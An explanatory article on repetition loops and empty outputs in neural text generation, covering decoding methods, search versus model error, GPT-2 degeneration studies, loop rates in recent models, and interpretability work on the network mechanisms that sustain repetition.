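# Repetition loops and empty translations in neural text generation

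## How does a neural model turn probabilities into text?

Neural text generation uses a neural network trained on large collections of human writing to produce text. Chatbots, translation systems and automatic summarisers work this way. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, selects one token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

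Most of the time the result is fluent prose, but two failures appear when people search for the text that the network gives the highest probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With a decoding rule that favors high probability, the continuation starts as a plausible sentence about a published study, then repeats the name of a university, the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, until the text breaks off.

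Translation models can fail by producing no text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a translation model's highest-scoring German output for each English sentence in a test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty.

The network only supplies probabilities, so bad text can come from bad probabilities or from a bad method of choosing words from them. Distinguishing the two causes takes a short calculation.

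### The probability of a whole text

A language model gets the probability of a text by multiplying next-token probabilities, as the chain rule of probability allows:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the input (a prompt, or the sentence to translate) and the *y*'s are the output tokens in order. For each factor, the network computes one raw score per token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Every token's probability is therefore greater than zero and less than one.

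The output ends when the model selects a special end token (EOS). This token is a candidate alongside the ordinary tokens at every step, including the first, and selecting it first produces an empty output. Aboulalaâ (2026) states in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that random sampling must eventually reach the end token with probability one. Otherwise, some of the probability goes to texts that never end.

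This example uses an invented model small enough to check by hand. Its vocabulary is "very", "good" and the end token. Its task is to translate the French "très bon", and the correct translation is "very good".

| Text so far | "very" | "good" | End token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| very | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| good | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| very good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

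The probability of "very good" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. The last factor is the probability of the end token. Without it, the product would be the total probability of all texts that begin with "very good".

The probability of a real text can be a product of hundreds of factors, which is inconveniently small, so programs add the factors' logarithms instead. The log-probability of "very good" is −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609 (using natural logarithms), and that of "good" is about −1.02. A value closer to zero means a more probable text. Each further token adds another negative number and lowers the score, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage unless their tokens are very predictable.

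Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens and undoing the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

For "very good", which counts as three tokens with its end token, the perplexity is about 1.71. On average, the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had faced 1.71 equally likely options. A model that gave all three tokens equal probability would score 3. Researchers usually compute perplexity on human writing that the model did not see in training, and lower is better. A low value means that the model predicts the next token well when a person wrote everything before it, but does not guarantee that the model will do well when it continues its own output.

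### Greedy decoding and beam search

The mode is the complete output to which the model gives the highest probability. In the invented model it is "good", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Every other output is less probable. The empty output has probability 0.10, and "very" on its own has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Outputs that begin with "very good" or "very very" have at most 0.25 and 0.15, because continuing a text cannot raise its probability. Longer outputs that begin with "good" have at most 0.02.

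A real vocabulary allows too many candidates to list. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that with 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Discarding beginnings, as above, can sometimes still find the mode, but this is far too slow for everyday use, so practical decoding rules take shortcuts.

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable next token. In the invented model, it takes "very" (0.5), then "good" (0.5), then the end token (0.8). The output, "very good", has probability 0.20, so greedy decoding misses the mode, "good", which has probability 0.36. It goes wrong at the first step, which it cannot undo. "Very" is more probable than "good" there (0.5 to 0.4), but the probability after "very" is spread over several continuations, while nearly all the probability after "good" goes to the end token. Stahlberg (2019) calls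 this the garden-path problem in the survey *Neural Machine Translation*.

Greedy decoding can also fail to stop. Suppose that after one or more "very"s, the probabilities of "very" and "good" swap, so that "very" has 0.5 and "good" has 0.3. Greedy decoding then enters a repetition loop, writing "very" until it reaches an external length limit. Ten "very"s in a row have a probability of only about 0.001, so the loop is far less probable than the mode, and random sampling from the altered model would still end soon.

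**Beam search** keeps several partial texts alive. At each step it extends every one of them by every possible token, compares the accumulated probabilities, and keeps the best *n*, where *n* is the beam size. Greedy decoding is the case *n* = 1. With *n* = 2 and the original table, the first step keeps "very" (0.5) and "good" (0.4) and drops the empty output (0.1). The second step produces these candidates:

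| Candidate | Probability | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good + end token | 0.36 | yes |
| very good | 0.25 | yes |
| very very | 0.15 | no |
| very + end token | 0.10 | no |
| good very | 0.02 | no |
| good good | 0.02 | no |

The best candidate is complete, so the search stops and returns "good". Beam search has found the mode here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. Stahlberg notes that it can return a less probable text than greedy decoding, because the greedy path may drop out of the beam at a step where other candidates score higher. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2 to 5 as a usual beam size for large language models. The unicorn text was generated with a beam size of 32.

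### Sampling and temperature

**Ancestral sampling** draws each token at random from the model's unaltered probabilities, given the tokens already drawn, rather than searching for the best text. Out of 1,000 runs of the invented model, about 360 would give "good", 200 "very good", 100 "very" and 100 an empty text. The other 240 or so would give longer strings such as "very very good". Each complete text comes up with the probability the model assigns to it, so Aboulalaâ recommends ancestral sampling to anyone who wants to study the model itself.

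In a real model, ancestral sampling almost never produces the mode. Aboulalaâ imagines a model whose most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The probability of drawing that token ten times in a row is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900, and most texts are much longer than ten tokens. Ancestral sampling and the search for the mode can therefore produce very different texts from the same model.

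Sampling, in turn, can pick tokens that make no sense in context. At any given point, the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them, each with a tiny probability, but together they may hold a few percent. If their share is 3 percent at each step (Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure), a text of 500 tokens has a chance of roughly one in four million of avoiding them all. Once the model picks one, it has to continue the text from there.

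**Temperature** is the usual way to move between random drawing and greedy decoding. It is a number *T* that divides the raw scores *z* before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the probable tokens gain, and above 1 the differences shrink. The effect is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5 one squares them, so the first row of the invented model, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, becomes 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and after division by their sum 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Doing this at every step gives the following probabilities for three complete outputs:

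| Temperature | "very good" | "good" | Empty output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

In this example, a low temperature pushes the output away from the mode, the most probable text. Temperature sharpens the distribution at each step separately, without accounting for what that step leads to. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) state in their survey of decoding methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that the limit at temperature zero is greedy decoding, which here gives "very good" rather than the mode.

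### Search error and model error

A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the mode. Greedy decoding made one above when it returned a text with probability 0.20 although another had 0.36. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. For example, the invented model gives "good", which leaves out half of "très bon", a higher probability than the full translation.

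Finding a text that the model considers more probable than the decoder's output is enough to prove a search error. Proving a model error requires a judgement from outside the model about which text is better. Here that judgement concerns adequacy, the degree to which a translation carries the full meaning of its source.

The two errors can also cancel out. Greedy decoding got the translation right because it missed the mode, while beam search, the more thorough method, got it wrong. The numbers in that example were chosen to produce this result, but Stahlberg, following an earlier paper by Murray and Chiang, describes a real sentence with the same structure. The English is "Her husband is a former Tory councillor." The model gives a German version that stops after "councillor" a higher probability than a longer one that mentions the Tories. Greedy decoding produces the longer version because,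 at the step where the two diverge, the word that continues the sentence is more probable than the full stop. Beam search with a wide beam keeps both versions, compares their total probabilities, and returns the shorter one, which omits the party.

### Stories and translations

It is easier to call an output wrong in some tasks than in others. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, from open-ended generation, where the input leaves much freedom about what comes next. Translation and summarisation are directed, continuing the unicorn story is open-ended, and some tasks, such as dialogue with a practical goal, lie in between.

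A directed task usually has a human reference to compare the output with. The standard automatic score in the translation studies is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with one or more human translations and penalizes outputs that are too short. Story generation has no such reference, because two good continuations may share hardly any words. Researchers instead compare statistical properties of generated and human text, or ask people to rate the results.

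Decoding methods also differ between translation and open-ended text. Beam search became the normal choice for translation, where the source sentence constrains the output. For open-ended text, *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes sampling as the more common choice, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. Greedy decoding is still used in both settings, partly because it takes little computation. Welleck and colleagues found it in Google's report on its Gemini models and as an option in the usual commercial interfaces, while OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search in 2024.

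## What happens when a language model writes its most probable text?

In open-ended writing, a language model that produces its most probable text usually starts repeating itself. Holtzman and colleagues named this failure neural text degeneration, meaning text that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". They blame decoding rules that aim for high probability.

Researchers working on story generation (Fan and colleagues, 2018) and dialogue (Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that rules favoring the most probable text produce grammatical writing with little variety. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a surprisingly good news article about unicorns. The article was generated by drawing words at random from the most probable candidates instead of searching for the most probable text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg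 and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of looping back to the 2018 work on stories and credits Holtzman and colleagues with bringing the problem to broad attention.

### Comparing GPT-2 with human writing

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from the web. They prompted it with up to 40 tokens from the start of documents that were not in its training data, and generated 5,000 continuations. Each continuation stopped at the end token or at 200 tokens.

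A continuation counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. Repetition that stopped before the end did not count. The paper also measures the perplexity of each kind of text under GPT-2 itself.

| Text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Share ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
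| Beam search, beam size 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |

The third column is one divided by the perplexity, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

On human text, GPT-2 was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among twelve equally likely options. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding rule should produce text about as predictable as human writing, rather than as predictable as possible.

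Greedy decoding is far from that target, and nearly three quarters of its texts end in a loop. Low perplexity and loops occur together because the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Low perplexity on a model's own output may therefore only mean that the output is repetitive.

Beam search reaches a slightly lower perplexity than greedy decoding and produces fewer than half as many loops. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the drop in loops largely to the shorter texts that wider beams produce, so it doesn't mean that a wider beam cures repetition.

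Ancestral sampling, also called pure sampling, produces text that is too unpredictable. The text loops no more often than human writing does, but its perplexity is nearly twice as high. If GPT-2's probabilities matched human writing exactly, text sampled from them would on average be as predictable as human writing. It is much less predictable, so the probabilities themselves must be inaccurate.

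### Would a better search find better text?

The loops could in principle be search errors, if GPT-2 gives good continuations an even higher probability.

The perplexities rule this out for the continuations that people wrote. At the average rates in the table, a human text of 200 tokens has a log-probability of about −503, while a beam search text of the same length has about −78. The beam search text is therefore about 10¹⁸⁴ times as probable. A perfect search that compared the two would return the beam search text, loop included, so this is a model error.

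A good text that nobody has written could still be more probable than the loop, but a more thorough search doesn't find one. With a beam size of 64 or more, GPT-2 stops immediately after the unicorn opening.

Human text mixes probable and improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token in two continuations of the same opening, one written by a person and one generated by beam search. The beam search continuation repeated one sentence over and over, and its probabilities varied far less from token to token than those of the human text. Human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several tokens in a row, and the less probable tokens tend to be the informative ones. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious.

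### Loops, blandness and incoherence

The word "degeneration" covers three different problems, and a text can have one without the others.

Loops are the easiest failure to recognize. Given an opening sentence about young whales stranded on the West Australian coast, beam search generated the claim that the number of stranded whales had increased by more than 50 percent in the past year. The claim appeared four times in two sentences, with small changes in wording.

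Blandness is easier to see across many texts than in one. A chatbot that gives everyone the same polite reply is bland, even if no reply repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which scores each text by the short word sequences it shares with the other texts in its set. Human texts score 0.31, while greedy decoding scores 0.50 and beam search 0.44, so each method's outputs resemble one another more than human texts do.

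Text produced by ancestral sampling is typically incoherent. Its whale story moves to an Australian food safety authority, then to seabirds that a "Holden CS118" has swept into the sea, and finally to the migration of an invented animal called the "umidauda". Its unicorn story turns into one about Bolivian cattle. Counting repeated phrases cannot detect this incoherence, because ancestral sampling's Self-BLEU (0.28) and share of loops are both slightly below those of human text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also had people judge how typical the sampled texts seemed.

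### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, the many improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

If senseless tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, as in the earlier example, a sample of 200 tokens contains about six of them. Greedy decoding avoids them all, because a more probable token is always available.

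This kind of error has little effect on perplexity on human text. If the model moved that 3 percent of probability to the sensible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its perplexity would fall only from 12.38 to about 12.0. A model can therefore predict human text well and still have a tail of unlikely tokens that ruins long random samples.

GPT-2 also had trouble returning to normal prose after a senseless token, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as the model confusing itself.

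Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but brings back repetition. At a temperature of 0.9, the perplexity was 10.25, already below the human value, and 0.66 percent of texts ended in a loop. Below 0.9, repetition increased sharply. Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95 percent.

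### How common are loops in current models?

GPT-2 learned only to predict web text. Developers also train current chat models on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning, and users usually sample from these models instead of decoding greedily. Pipis and colleagues write that looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, although it has returned in reasoning models.

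Recent measurements mostly cover models with public weights, so they may not apply to closed commercial systems. Definitions of a loop also differ between measurements, so the percentages are hard to compare directly.

Pipis and colleagues came closest to repeating the greedy experiment. They gave competition mathematics problems to four instruction-tuned, non-reasoning models and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did, but they had more opportunity to loop because their length limit was 30,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 and 3,000 for the other two. Even so, the first two models looped far less under greedy decoding than GPT-2, which usually looped within 200 tokens.

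In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested sampling at a temperature of 0.6, using the developers' recommended settings where these existed. They counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated stretch covered at least 60 tokens. Some prompts asked for ordinary prose, others for structured output such as tables, lists, logs or data files. Responses were limited to 3,000 tokens.

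| Model | Prose with a loop | Structured output with a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | – | 33.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 1.1% |

Loops are rare in prose here, but every model except Gemma often loops in structured output. Structured output repeats its format by design, which may make it easier for a loop to start. The Qwen3 models also write a block of reasoning before they answer, so their figures do not reflect instruction tuning alone. Larger models seem to loop less. On another set of prompts, 15.6 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses looped, compared with 4.5 percent for the newer Qwen3.6-35B.

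Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, also found less repetition in larger models, though models with 70 and 120 billion parameters still repeated text. In three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 12.4 percent of generated tokens continued a sequence of at least four tokens that had already appeared. This is a share of tokens, not of texts that loop, and some of the prompts asked for exact copying, where repetition is correct.

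Loops can also appear long after the point where Holtzman and colleagues stopped generating text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens with 16 open models, including instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They started each text with a few neutral words, such as "Actually,", and left out the chat template, the formatting that normally separates a user's message from the model's reply. They used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1.

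A text counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5 percent of the text. By this definition, 6.8 percent of the texts were degenerate, from 1.9 percent for the DeepSeek models to 10.3 percent for the Qwen models. More than 96 percent of these repetitions continued until the length limit. On average, they began after about 3,000 characters in DeepSeek's texts and after more than 6,000 in Qwen's. A continuation of 200 tokens, usually about 1,000 characters of English, would have ended well before these average starting points.

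## Why does a repetition, once begun, keep going?

Each copy of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to another. At the start of a text, "oranges" is one of many plausible words after "I love". After "I love oranges. I love", its probability is usually higher because it has already followed "I love" once. If the decoding rule selects "oranges" again, a third copy becomes even more probable.

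Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and for phrases sampled randomly rather than taken from human text. A random phrase has no history of repetition in human writing, so the rise in its probability must come from the copies in the context.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

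Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect on whole sentences. They trained a language model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the model's probability for every token in every copy.

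In all three sets, more than 90 percent of the tokens had a higher probability after a single earlier copy than at their first occurrence. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then leveled off. The share of tokens that greedy decoding would reproduce, because they were the model's top choice, followed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

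The researchers added the copies themselves, so the experiment shows that copies in the context cause the change in probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show which part of the network produces this effect.

As sentences were repeated, those with a higher initial probability rose in probability faster and reached a higher maximum. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, since it produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability. Models are unlikely to be imitating loops in human writing, because only about 0.02 percent of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence before them. However, names and set phrases do recur in long documents, so a model needs some ability to copy from earlier text.

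Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as each repeated token is the top candidate, even if its probability is only 0.3. Random sampling can leave at any token. The chance that it completes another lap is the product of the token probabilities, as this calculation for an invented ten-token phrase shows:

| Probability of each repeated token | Chance of another full copy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
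| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

Sampling easily escapes a repetition loop at first, but if self-reinforcement raises the probability of the repeated tokens close to 1, even sampling will usually stay in the loop for many repetitions.

Departing from the repeated phrase can also weaken the tendency to continue it. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that models could return to good text after a repetitive opening, which seems to conflict with self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues point out that this work used ancestral sampling. Once a random draw changes the sentence, the words before the next token no longer match the earlier copies, so they provide less support for copying.

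### Loops in a model without memory

A loop does not require self-reinforcement to begin. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, analyze a much simpler generator, a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities describes it completely. Here is an invented example with four words:

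| Current word | the | north | town | of | End token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| north | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| town | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| of | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from "the", greedy decoding picks "north", then "of", then "the" again. Each next word in the chain depends only on the current word, so the same word always has the same successor, and the output repeats "the north of" without end.

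Random sampling, by contrast, returns from "the" to "the" in three steps with probability 0.62. The path through "north" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.42, and the path through "town" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20. The text ends before returning to "the" with probability 0.38.

Fu and colleagues summarize the tendency to repeat in one number, the average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

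*B* is the transition table without the end token, *n* is the number of words, and ζ is the share of entries in *B* that are above zero, so ζ*n* is the average number of possible successors per word. The diagonal entries of *B*ᵏ give each word's chance of returning to itself after *k* steps, and the trace (tr) is their sum. The exponent is 2*k* because a repetition takes two loops of the same length in a row.

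In the example, five of the sixteen entries are above zero, so ζ*n* = 1.25. Every loop takes a multiple of three steps, so the first nonzero term is at *k* = 3. It equals 3 × 0.62² / 1.25³, or about 0.59. The later terms shrink quickly, and the sum is about 0.74. Greedy decoding replaces the largest entry in each row with 1 and the others with 0. Then ζ*n* = 1, every third term equals 3, and the sum is infinite. *R* is therefore an index and not a true probability, despite its name.

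Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to the structure of language, particularly to "high-inflow" words, which are likely to follow many other words. In the example, "of" has the highest inflow, 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, because it can follow both nouns. If "town" always ended the text instead, the chance of returning to "the" would fall from 0.62 to 0.42.

In a translation experiment, sentences with more high-inflow pairs contained more repetition, but this is only a correlation. For a stronger test, Fu and colleagues merged pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary units and trained language models on the result. With temperature sampling, 25.4 percent of words had already occurred shortly before under the ordinary vocabulary, compared with 18.0 percent under the merged one. This supports a causal role for inflow, though merging also changes what counts as a word, which may itself affect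 the percentages.

The Markov account explains how a text returns to an earlier word, but not why later passes through the loop become more likely. In the example, each pass through "north" has a probability of 0.42, whether it is the first or the hundredth. Xu and colleagues object that real models use much more of the context than the last word. Fu and colleagues extend their result to such models, but they assume that the deviations from the Markov chain are small, independent and zero on average. Self-reinforcement violates that assumption because it repeatedly raises the probability of the same tokens.

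### Copying inside the network

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each available token a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current hidden state.
- A feed-forward network processes each token separately. It contains thousands of units called neurons, and the more active a neuron is, the more strongly it adds its own fixed pattern to the hidden state.

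An induction head is an attention head that can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. At the final "e" in the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head attends strongly to the "c" that followed an earlier "e" and copies it, which continues the loop. Each repetition adds another example of "e" followed by "c", so the head has more matching text to copy from.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons with a similar role. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest ones in Gemma-2B kept rising as the repetition continued. The last layer contained the most of these neurons,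 and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak.

Repetition neurons could become more active because of a loop rather than cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui tested the effect of switching them off. In 100 new texts per model, they set these neurons to zero from the point where the text began to repeat. This removed the repetition in up to 25 percent of cases, and in up to 35 percent with the best settings. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a smaller effect. The repetition neurons are therefore a partial cause, but most of the loops continued without them.

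Hiraoka and Inui also ran the opposite test, making the repetition neurons more active in texts that had not repeated. In one text, about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished the current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying of earlier text. Forcing random neurons on also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer than forcing on the repetition neurons did, so disturbing the network in almost any way may cause some repetition.

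The link between these neurons and induction heads is less certain. In Gemma-2B, the two are concentrated in some of the same layers, but in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B their layers do not match strongly. Even a strong match would only be a correlation, because Hiraoka and Inui did not switch off the heads to see whether the neurons still responded.

### The same loop from different prompts

Two identical loops may come from different processes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, prompted three Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82 percent of these openings led to repetition. The figure for GPT-2 was 74 percent, but under a different definition of a loop.

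For each "natural" loop, researchers built a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. The model then produced the same loop, this time by continuing an obvious pattern in the prompt. The researchers could then compare the network's behavior in the two cases while it wrote identical text.

The repeated tokens were highly probable from the start in the natural loops, but in the copied loops their probabilities started much lower and rose sharply over the first few cycles. Part of the difference in starting probability comes from the experiment's design, because the natural phrases were already the model's top choices after their own openings, while the second prompt presents the phrase without that opening.

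Mahaut and Franzon also estimated, for each attention head in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whether its output favored the next token of the loop or the most probable alternative. Two heads favored the loop in both conditions. In natural loops, however, they reached full strength only after about two cycles. By then the text contains enough copies to resemble the second prompt, so a loop that starts another way may later activate the copying mechanism.

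Other heads differed between the conditions. One promoted the loop only after natural prompts, and another only after copied ones. Many heads each contributed a little to natural loops, whereas in copied loops most heads were nearly neutral and a few promoted leaving the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

These measurements are correlational. They show what each head's output favored, but the researchers did not switch off individual heads to test whether the loop depended on them. The results still give reason to doubt that one mechanism explains every loop.

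### Why can't a model repeat one word forever?

Some models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama, eventually switch to unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times, even though self-reinforcement should make this easy. Because any user can trigger this failure, it is also a security weakness.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the phenomenon to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives far more attention than its content justifies. Researchers believe sinks help models write fluently by absorbing weight that attention heads do not need elsewhere.

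In Llama 2, the attention sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from all later ones. A neuron in a later layer then responds by adding very large values to that token's hidden state, and these values attract attention in the layers above.

A long run of one word dilutes the influence of the text before it. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. If the text consists of a five-token instruction followed by 500 copies of "dog", and each token has equal weight, the instruction contributes only 1 percent of the average. The other 99 percent comes from "dog", so the result is almost the same as for a single "dog" at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the hidden state of the last copy approaches that of the word on its own. In Llama 2, the output of the first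 attention layer was already close to this limit after 500 copies.

The first layer therefore marks each repeated word as if it were the first token. The repeated words also become attention sinks, receiving abnormally high attention, and the model's output goes wrong.

The similar attention patterns are only a correlation, but Yona and colleagues also tested the neurons directly. Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly reduced the abnormally large values for both the first token and the repeated words, which shows that the neurons cause these values. The main evidence that the large values then lead to unrelated text is a targeted correction based on this account, which the paper reports worked without harming the model's other abilities.

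The account covers long runs of a single token and does not directly explain loops of phrases or sentences. But it shows that repetition can eventually damage the computation that sustains it, so a probability of repeating that rises over the first hundred copies may later fall.

### Can editing one neuron stop a loop?

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, permanently changed parts of Google's Gemma 4 models. These models often loop when a user asks for a long factual list, such as all 88 constellations. The study distinguishes two forms:

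- In a **tight loop**, the model repeats the same short sequence of tokens exactly.
- In a **soft loop**, the list continues but its entries become identical. The smallest model, E2B, listed 47 mostly correct constellations and then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41 numbers.

A soft loop isn't exact copying, because the item number still increases correctly. The model repeats the answer while it continues the format.

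Lazaridis and colleagues estimated which neurons made the repeated token more likely, then altered the strongest candidates and generated complete answers. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output reduced the number of loops in 128 answers from 13 to 0. Setting the top three candidates to zero instead left four loops, on other constellation names, so other neurons evidently could also sustain the repetition.

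The 128 answers were also used to choose the edit, which makes the result look better than it is. On 96 new answers, the one-neuron edit reduced the number of loops only from six to four. It removed five loops and created three, a difference that could easily be chance.

Larger edits did better on new answers. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so it selects a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks for each token. Its edit switched off three of these blocks.

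| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 expert blocks | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The experiment can show causation because the researchers changed the components and then measured the output. For E4B, the edit beat all five random edits of the same size, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. For 31B, this was clear only with reasoning, since the model rarely looped without it. For 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. All the loops occurred on rewordings of four prompts from the search, so it's unclear how far the edits generalize.

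A successful edit does not show that the edited neurons form a dedicated "loop circuit". When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their analysis on other looping answers from the same models, the ranking of neurons changed greatly, and the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had first picked. In E2B, the best place to edit was also earlier than the layers that contributed most directly to the repeated token.

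Stopping a loop doesn't necessarily produce the missing answer. After the two-neuron edit, E2B's lists contained about 70 percent of the items they should have included, down from about 80 percent, and more of its answers reached the length limit. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models often replaced exact loops with endless attempts to correct themselves.

### Removing the repeated text from attention

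If earlier copies sustain a loop, hiding them from the model should stop it. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this by deleting entries from the key-value cache, where a transformer stores attention data for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. The written text stays the same, but attention heads can no longer attend to the tokens whose entries were deleted.

Xu, Wu and colleagues observed that during a loop, some attention heads concentrate on a short stretch at the end of the text. LoopGuard checks for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated ending from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens to preserve the start of the instructions, along with a sparse sample of the earlier text and some recent tokens from outside the loop.

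LoopGuard was tested with greedy decoding on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts designed to cause loops. Some prompts required extracting data from long, noisy documents in a strict format, while others required repeatedly drafting, correcting and expanding a text. With the full cache, 93.5 to 100 percent of outputs looped until the limit of 2,500 tokens, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 percent with LoopGuard.

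Deleting cache entries at regular intervals, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8 percent of outputs looping, so a smaller cache is not enough to stop the loops. The comparison is good causal evidence that access to the repeated text keeps these loops going, at least in two small models. It does not show that the concentrated heads are responsible, because LoopGuard removes the text for every head at once.

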